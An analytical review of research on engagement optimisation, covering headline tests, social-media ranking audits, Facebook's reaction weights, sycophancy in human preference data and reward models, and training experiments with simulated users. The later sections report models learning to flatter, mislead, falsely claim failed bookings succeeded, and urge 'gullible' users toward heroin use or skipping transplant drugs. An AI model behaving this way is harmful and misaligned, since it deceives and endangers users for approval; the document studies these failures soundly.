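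In 8,977 Upworthy tests, the effect of a headline's concreteness on its click rate depended on how concrete the competing headlines were. In tests with the vaguest headlines, the predicted click rate was 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. In tests with the most concrete headlines, it was 1.06% for a more concrete headline and 1.17% for a vaguer one. About half of the tests fell in the range where extra vagueness significantly increased clicks, and about 9% fell in the range where it significantly reduced them. Upworthy's visitors may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines, so these proportions could differ on other sites.

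Concreteness is also only a rough measure of how much information is missing from a headline. The title about the two mothers describes the situation concretely and leaves out only the outcome. The original title scores high because it contains a name, even though most readers learned nothing from the name. A good hook probably includes enough information to make the missing piece seem worth having. For example, the baiting biopsy answer names its topic (how laboratories report results) but leaves out one detail.

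### Sharing with an audience

Anger does much better when the measure is whether people share an article. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2012) tracked 6,956 *New York Times* articles over three months in 2008, 20% of which reached the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Human raters scored 2,566 of the articles for the emotions they evoked. The analysis adjusted for how interesting, surprising and useful each article was, and for how long it was prominent on the home page.

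The table shows their results alongside the Upworthy results. Each figure is the change associated with an increase of one standard deviation in the emotion. A standard deviation measures how much articles or headlines typically differ in that emotion.

| Emotion | Chance of reaching the most e-mailed list (Berger and Milkman) | Odds of a click (Robertson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +34% | No clear effect |
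| Anxiety or fear | +21% | −0.7% |
| Sadness | −16% | +0.7% |
| Awe (articles) or joy (headlines) | +30% | −0.9% |

The effect sizes aren't comparable, because reaching a top list differs from getting a click, and because the newspaper's raters judged whole articles while the Upworthy analysis counted words in headlines. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the effects differ in direction because clicking is private, while sharing is public and depends on how people want to appear to others. That is plausible, but no one randomized whether readers had an audience, and the two studies also differ in site, period and measure.

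Berger and Milkman attribute the sharing results to arousal, which readies people to act. They tested this with 45 people who read about an airline damaging a band's guitars. In the angrier version, the airline refused to pay. Its readers reported more arousal and rated their likelihood of sharing the story at 5.71 out of 7, against 3.37 for the milder version. The experiment was small and measured intentions rather than actual sharing, but it supports a causal role for anger that the newspaper data alone could not establish. In the newspaper data, practical usefulness also raised an article's chance of reaching the most-emailed list, about as much as awe did.

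People choosing in private don't always prefer calm material. In an experiment described by UC Davis, the communication researcher Richard Huskey asked people to choose between pairs of film summaries. They preferred summaries that were both very negative and very exciting, and their preference for negative ones grew after they looked at upsetting pictures. This result doesn't overturn the Upworthy one, because people may want things from a horror film that they wouldn't want from the news. Still, it is unsafe to assume that high-arousal material loses its appeal when people choose without an audience.

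The best-known claim about sharing comes from William Brady and colleagues, who reported in 2017 that tweets about contested political issues got about 20% more retweets for each word that expressed both emotion and moral judgment. They called this effect moral contagion. Burton, Cruz and Hahn reexamined it in 2021 using several sets of tweets and found that a model based on moral-emotional words predicted sharing no better than a deliberately absurd one based on how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared. Brady's group later published a preregistered replication and meta-analysis that supports a positive average effect.

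Part of the disagreement may come from real differences between topics. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals. On topics of structural governance, the effect weakened or reversed once the analysis accounted for very active users. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that mentioning political opponents predicted sharing much more strongly than emotional language did. A count of emotional words would therefore miss much of what makes political posts spread.

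### What engagement ranking adds

These studies of sharing can't show what a ranking algorithm contributes, because people who follow angry accounts will see and share angry posts even in a chronological feed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) separated the algorithm's influence from that of the accounts people follow. They studied Twitter, whose algorithm ranked tweets by how likely each user was to reply, retweet, linger or otherwise engage. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Each participant then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

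Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. The differences in expressed sadness and anxiety were about half as large. Readers also felt angrier after reading the algorithm's tweets, by 0.27 standard deviations, but slightly happier too. Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations. GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results when it labelled the same tweets from their text alone, so the pattern doesn't depend only on how readers interpreted tone.

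Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones they were shown. Overall, participants rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political choices lower, by 0.18, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but it was misleading for politics, where the algorithm added the most anger. This gap between engagement and stated preferences fits the impulse-and-reflection models of Kleinberg and colleagues, but the audit doesn't show that impulse caused it.

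Some kinds of engagement may be more misleading than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They used a language model to identify the values each post expressed, such as caring or tradition, and compared these with the values users said they held. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed and −0.15 for the values the algorithm amplified.

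Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but replies hardly matched them (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to object, and X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues propose that this creates a loop in which arguing with a post brings more posts to argue with. Their evidence for the loop is thin, because they had value labels for only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies were a small share of engagement. A replication again found a mismatch between amplified and stated values for Democrats, but a very slight match for Republicans.

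### Facebook's weights for emoji reactions

Facebook's emoji reactions provided something close to a natural test of emotional approval signals. In 2016 the company added five to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports, from internal documents, that from 2017 Facebook's ranking algorithm counted any reaction as five likes, on the theory that posts which drew many reactions kept people engaged. So an angry face promoted a post as much as a heart did. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, encouraged a user to click the angry face to show dislike, although doing so would bring more posts of the same kind.

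In 2018 Facebook reorganized its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that Facebook's internal scoring gave one point for a like, five for a reaction and 30 for a significant comment. The company's tests showed that people spent less time on the site, as it had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had gotten worse.

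The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement and that they tried to avoid them, but "ultimately 'you use what works.'" These are the parties' own accounts, and the parties had an interest in blaming the algorithm. However, they describe how optimizing for engagement also changes what people write, which an audit of existing posts cannot detect.

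In 2018, Facebook lowered the weight of every reaction to four likes. By 2019, its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. Facebook lowered the weight of reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, and that September it set the weight of anger to zero and raised love and sad to two. According to Merrill and Oremus, the data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. The published account gives no sample or effect size. Facebook also adjusted other signals around that time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the anger weight.

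The change may have had so little downside because angry reactions were rare. People clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% as many points as likes did. Removing those points would have left most of the ranking unchanged while sharply demoting the few posts that depended on angry reactions.

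### Remedies and their costs

Facebook's software could also halve the score of a post it judged harmful, which was enough to push down an ordinary post with a score of a few hundred. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved. The correction derived by Shapira and colleagues avoids this failure in principle, because it bases the size of the penalty on how much reward the unwanted trait earns.

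Demoting clickbait had a more visible effect on publishers. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias recount that Upworthy and its imitators used curiosity headlines widely until Facebook began showing them to fewer people. It is unclear how much the demotion contributed to the decline of these headlines, because readers were also getting used to the style. In the Upworthy tests, run on the publisher's own site, click rates fell steeply between early 2013 and the spring of 2015. Robertson and colleagues think this happened because the headlines worked best while they were new, although changes in Upworthy's audience could also have contributed.

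Another remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of roughly 20 they had rated. Compared with the engagement ranking, this selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It also contained less hostility between political groups, but almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the hostility fell greatly, and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. The simulation could not measure any loss of engagement, and the engagement algorithm had already chosen about half of the tweets available to it.

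Platforms rarely get enough survey answers to rank content by them alone. A company can still learn from surveys that something is wrong, as Facebook did in 2018, but it has to be willing to act. Hagey and Horwitz describe a 2020 internal memo about a proposal to stop boosting posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already made the change for civic and health topics, and early tests suggested that it reduced false content. According to the memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it substantially lowered the company's measure of meaningful interactions.

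Outside researchers have since measured that kind of downside by using browser extensions to rearrange people's feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and demoted insults and moral outrage. Others added news from credible sources, or political posts that both parties' supporters would probably value.

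On average, the alternative feeds narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so less divisive ranking did not always reduce engagement. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The feeds with added news, and those with posts that challenged political stereotypes, accounted for most of that decline. The feed that demoted outrage reduced hostility without a statistically significant worsening of reported experience.

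The effects are small, and the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The effects are also close to those of an experiment published in 2025 in which, as Stray and colleagues report, Piccardi's team demoted polarizing posts on X for ten days and narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points. Removing the algorithm seems to do less. Experiments that returned people to a chronological feed, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and more recently on X, did not change hostility between parties. None of these experiments had emotional arousal as its main outcome, so they show more about the downsides of changing a feed than about how much calmer it became.

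### What carries over to language models

Optimization is probably stronger for language models than for feeds, because a feed can only choose among posts people have already written, while a model writes new text for each user. Upworthy's editors tested about four headlines per story, whereas a model in training may produce many thousands of answers and shift towards those that score well. The Polish and Spanish parties are a closer comparison to models than feeds are, because they changed their own writing to suit what the feed rewarded. The parties had reservations about doing so, which a model may not have.

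The sharing results apply least to chatbots, because someone who e-mails an article thinks about the person who will receive it, while the woman asking about her biopsy has no audience. The success of anger and moral outrage on social media is therefore weak evidence that training on thumbs-up clicks would make a chatbot angry or moralizing. Headline clicks were private, as a chat is, and headlines with fear or moral language did slightly worse than average. But a headline has to attract someone with no prior interest in the story, while the woman has already asked her question and the fear concerns her own body. We can't tell from the Upworthy tests whether that kind of fear would keep her writing.

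Curiosity doesn't depend on having an audience, and the teaser also drew the most messages in the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. If the headline results hold in conversation, a model trained to get replies would learn hooks that describe the topic specifically but withhold the answer. A filter that looked only for vague phrases such as "one surprising thing" would miss many of these hooks.

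The gap between what people respond to and what they say they value should also carry over to chatbots, but its size will depend on the training signal. Comparing two answers or clicking the thumbs-up is closer to answering the question in the Twitter audit than to lingering on a tweet. Training on such ratings should therefore amplify anger less than training on conversation length. It could still teach a chatbot to join in a user's contempt for political opponents, since ranking tweets by people's stated preferences did not remove that kind of hostility.

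Facebook's experience with reactions applies most directly to language models, because a developer who trains a model on emoji reactions also has to choose a weight for each one. A developer who gave them all the same positive weight would be counting anger at an answer as praise. Setting the angry face's weight to zero would fix that, but the model would still be rewarded for stirring emotion when users responded with hearts.

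## Evidence from human ratings and reward models

The biopsy calculations used an assumed 60% to 40% preference among raters for heated answers. Researchers have measured rater preferences, but they have studied agreement and cheerfulness far more than emotional arousal, and an answer can have one of these traits without the others. Suppose the woman had written that doctors order a biopsy only when they already know it is cancer. A cheerful answer could correct her, a curt one could agree with her, and an alarming one could do either.

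### Agreement with the user

In an early test, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how strongly each feature predicted the choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

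Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on answers to 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. But the corrections gave no reasons, while each agreeing answer was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so some of the 95% probably reflects a preference for detail and polish. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, though for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

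Crowdworkers also usually preferred the corrections that came with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's mistaken belief, and they couldn't look anything up. Their errors are therefore better evidence of how easily a fluent answer fools people than of how much people enjoy agreement.

The same reward model could increase or reduce sycophancy. When it selected the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But repeating users' mistakes became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

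The regression on HH-RLHF didn't distinguish agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction in HH-RLHF and two other datasets. One was Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers to their own prompts. The other was Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries choose among four answers. An LLM judge labelled whether each user's claim was valid and graded how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

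| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many comparisons were ties, especially in Community Alignment. Among the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

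Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these modest gaps weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Part of the preference is indeed for agreeing with people who are right. But 59% is close to the 60–40 preference in the biopsy example, which strong training turned into a 94% share of heated answers. The preference also doesn't reliably disappear when the user is wrong. On Chatbot Arena, it was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, and it roughly doubled from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose.

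Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, so the figure of 23.4 fits Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that raters are most biased when they judge answers addressed to them. But Community Alignment's annotators also started their own conversations, and they slightly disfavoured agreement with invalid moral claims. The choice of annotators, their instructions and the answers they choose between may matter at least as much.

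### Flattery added to the same answer

Answers in these datasets differ in many ways besides agreement, so a cleaner test is to rewrite one answer and change a single trait. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The sycophancy test used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A language model rewrote an answer to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote the result to remove the sycophancy. The study compared these two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, which reduced the risk that side effects of rewriting would decide the outcome.

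Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the sycophantic version about half the time. LLM judges built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore introduce a preference for sycophancy that the raters didn't have.

The four reward models in the study favored sycophantic answers about as often as people did, or slightly less. But their choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of the pairs. Random choices would differ on about 50%, so the reward models were poor at predicting when people like flattery.

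The test also measures reactions to praise more than reactions to agreement with errors. In one example, the rewrite tells the user "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and calls the question insightful, although the user had only asked what exercise is good for. People were indifferent to this kind of padding, but they may not be indifferent to a chatbot taking their side in a quarrel.

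Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding training data. They took human comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted trait and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include it. The rewritten answer was still labeled the loser, so every new example counted against the trait. After further training on these examples and some ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, the models' average disagreement with people across the five traits fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

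Most of the improvement came from vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did and the new data widened the gap. A developer who thinks people are too fond of flattery might accept that result, but one who wants a reward model to match human judgment would need to check which way it errs before correcting it.

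### Cheerful and expressive tone

LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, noticed that newer models sounded more emotional. Its April 2025 study, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, tested whether this won votes. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and was told to ignore the user's messages and how happy or sad the topic was. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, positive answers 59%, and negative answers, such as mildly dismissive ones, only 36%.

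These win rates don't hold content fixed, and some of the advantage comes from other features of cheerful answers. When LMArena added length and formatting to its regression, the gap between very positive and neutral tone shrank by more than a third. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone, but this comparison is rough because LMArena doesn't explain in the post how it scaled the features. The coefficient for emojis was slightly below zero. Adjusting for style and tone lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which had strong emotional appeal, and raised the ranking of the more subdued Claude 3.7.

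Tone can also correlate with correctness, which the regression doesn't measure. LMArena's example of a negative answer scolds the user for unnecessary wording in a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong. Someone could vote against it because of the scolding, the mistake or both.

The tone people prefer also depends heavily on the setting. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for traits they had not chosen in advance. They trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to break the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, and a language model named each feature after reading examples. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers because correctness could decide which answer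 people preferred.

An LLM judge looked for the same traits in each dataset so that the datasets could be compared. An informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis, helped answers considerably on Chatbot Arena. In PRISM, whose annotators discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion, it hurt answers more than any other trait did. On Reddit, comments that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance were 10 percentage points more likely to win. Developers often mix such datasets, so a model may learn an average of these preferences that suits none of the settings well.

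Both audits cover Community Alignment, which helps separate the effect of positivity from that of agreement. Optimistic answers that left out criticism had a 12-point higher chance of winning there, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found hardly any preference for agreement. A one-standard-deviation increase in focus on emotions, empathy and well-being lowered the odds of winning by only about 2%. The annotators apparently liked hopeful answers but didn't much care whether an answer took their side or discussed feelings. However, the two audits measured their traits differently, and neither randomized them.

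### How flattering answers affect the people who receive them

Preference datasets record which answer people chose but not how it affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested such effects in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the poster's behavior. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

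The table shows the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varied style (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varied source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
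| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined apologizing, acting to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Trust in the adviser's competence and integrity also rose by 6–9% in the first and third experiments. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. These results come from stated intentions and messages written for a study, so they don't show whether anyone's real relationship suffered.

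The first experiment also tested warmth separately from approval, with half of the replies in a warm, human-like style and half in a neutral, machine-like one. Warmth had no significant effect of its own on rated quality, intention to return, belief in being right or willingness to repair. It only modestly changed how approval affected trust in the adviser's integrity. People gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in either style. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of a third of a point, so it doesn't rule out a mild preference for warmth like the one in LMArena's votes. But it suggests that making a sycophantic chatbot sound less friendly would do little to protect its users.

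The ratings are more like a thumbs-up than a comparison between replies, since each person saw only one kind of reply. They also cover only approving and disapproving replies, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the disapproving chatbot in the live experiment was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody had established that these users were in the wrong, and some may have given low ratings because the chatbot was unfair. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point, since many outsiders had already judged them.

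Chatbots commonly wrote approving replies. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts in which forum members had judged the writer to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

### Scoring instructions that confuse support with agreement

Scoring instructions for an LLM judge can also mix warmth with agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

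They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show one of these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average. Models trained on instructions that favoured the opposite of the value did so in 36.9%, and a model trained with a value-neutral judge did so in 37.9%. The gap between the two versions was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points.

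The effect is small given that the researchers picked values likely to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. However, the gap was still growing when training stopped. The cause is easy to fix in principle, because instructions for supportiveness could reward correcting someone kindly. Human raters might need similar guidance, since raters told only to favor "supportive" answers must decide for themselves whether support includes disagreement.

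### Emotional arousal

None of these studies measured arousal directly. The closest evidence comes from win rates on LMArena (now called Arena), where answers with stronger emotion beat answers with milder emotion of the same kind. Very positive answers beat positive ones 55% of the time, and very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena takes this as support for the idea that people prefer emotional replies, whether positive or negative, to dry, factual ones.

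A preference for high arousal would produce that pattern, but so would other things. Arena points out that some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun and then vote for the one that does it with conviction. In its example of a very negative answer, which isn't obviously emotional, a user asks when Egypt was carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that the question is nonsense. Voters may have liked such answers because they were right. The five labels also mostly track valence, so a cold dismissal and a furious rant could both count as very negative, though only the rant is high in arousal.

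The remaining studies combine arousal with other traits. The expressive tone that Movva and colleagues examined includes jokes and slang-like informality as well as exclamations. Bharadwaj and colleagues added enthusiasm and praise in the same rewrite, and the warm replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were friendly rather than agitated. Teaser endings and the emotions most useful for bait (fear, guilt and anger) hardly appear in any of this work.

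So the 60–40 preference for heated biopsy answers remains an assumption, and even its direction is uncertain. Researchers could test it with the rewriting method by presenting the same facts in a calm and an agitated version, with separate pairs for pleasant and unpleasant emotions. They could ask people who are actually waiting for a biopsy result to rate the answers, then ask again a few days later, when it is clear whether the fear was useful.

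## Training experiments with simulated users and audiences

Preference data can show whether raters reward heated answers, but only a training experiment can show what a model learns from that reward. Most such experiments use language models to simulate the users. This is cheap and spares real people from harmful replies, but the results depend on how accurately the models imitate real users.

### A model rewarded for cheerfulness

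*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an early accident at OpenAI in its collection of cases in which AI systems met their objectives in unexpected ways. A team that included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano trained a GPT model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment, without any audience. Whatever the prompt, the text ended up describing a wedding party. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

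The reward model probably scored weddings slightly higher than other happy events. When the KL penalty is too weak, a small difference like this is enough for one theme to dominate the output. The reward depended only on how pleasant the text was, and the result was easy to spot. A reward that depends on an audience's reaction can teach a model habits that are harder to notice.

### Competing for customers, voters and likes

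In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in three tasks. The models turned Amazon product descriptions into one-paragraph sales pitches, candidates' biographies into short campaign speeches, and news articles into social media posts meant to get the most likes. The instructions for all three tasks required the models to stay faithful to the source.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter, washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and then chose one of the messages.

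El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and discards the other. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each persona thought of the two messages. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

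A single round of choosing the better of two messages selects only mildly for the traits that win. If heated biopsy answers won 60% of their comparisons with calm ones, training a model to imitate the winners would raise the share of heated answers from 20% to only about 23%. The gains in the experiment were similarly modest, with the trained models winning 50.1% to 57.5% of the simulated choices against their untrained versions.

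GPT-4o then checked the messages for five unwanted features. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found each one.

| Task and feature | Qwen: before | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: before | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
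| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Most of the rates rose, but the relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 188.6% under text feedback, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Its misrepresentation rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, which is about five more pitches in 1,024. Llama's social media disinformation fell under both methods, although its posts got more likes than before.

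The paper's abstract also pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. It lists a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, it lists Llama's 4.9-point gain under text feedback with increases in disinformation (22.3%) and populism (12.5%) from Qwen under rejection fine-tuning, where the gain was only 2.4 points. The social media figures, by contrast, all come from Qwen with text feedback. The mismatches don't change the direction of the results, but they make the trade-off between success and honesty look more exact than it was.

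None of the five features is emotional arousal. "Disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80, which is false but hardly more alarming.

The populism measure comes closer to engagement bait, because GPT-4o checked the speeches for "charged" language such as "fight for the people". Before training, Qwen or Llama might call a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, the speech for the same candidate attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". About a quarter of speeches already contained populist language before training, and training raised that share by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

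This was also one of the more robust results. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation rose again for both models under both methods. On average, election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

To check whether the simulated customers' preferences matched people's, El and Zou asked people to compare product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the strength of the evidence because it assumes the 925 choices were independent, when 38 people made them about only 49 products. The test also covered only sales, where emotion probably matters less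 than in speeches or posts.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated user feedback closer to a chatbot's thumbs-up button. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and placed it in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned |
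|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful urge, such as drinking, theft or violence | To encourage the urge |
| Booking help | A request for a reservation, which the booking tool always fails to make | To claim success or cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice on an action | Uncertainty about a risky step, such as skipping medication | To play down the risk so that the user goes ahead |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's own opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

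A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model that wrote the replies on both sets with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which is similar to DPO but needs only answers labelled good or bad, rather than pairs of answers to the same prompt. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

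Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The trained model told a chef who had recovered from heroin addiction that "a small hit" before a critic's visit was a great idea. It suggested that a transplant patient who felt well take "a little break" from the drug that prevents organ rejection.

The researchers built these incentives into the simulation. Users in therapy talk rated encouragement highly, and users who took the risky action consistently enjoyed it and gave later replies higher ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is somewhat unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn to earn such rewards despite its safety training, but it doesn't measure how often real users provide them.

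A model may learn to encourage harmful behavior even if few users reward it for doing so. In another version of the therapy-talk experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Notes given to the model described these users as gullible and the rest as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the gullible users while giving sensible advice to nearly everyone else.

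The theory of preference optimization predicts this. The formula for the optimal tuned model applies to each prompt separately, and the notes are part of the prompt. Sensible ratings from 98% of users therefore don't correct what the model writes for the other 2%, if the model can tell the two groups apart and training includes enough of the smaller one.

In one example, a restaurant owner says that he shouted at his sous-chef, snapped at his wife and wants to control his anger. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his courage and suggested looking for the causes of the anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were "weak and incompetent", that he should yell more often, and that he deserved to be "treated like a god". This second reply stirs both anger and pride, and ends by asking whether he is ready to dominate his life.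 Conversations in this setting stopped after one reply, so the question could improve the rating but could not draw another message.

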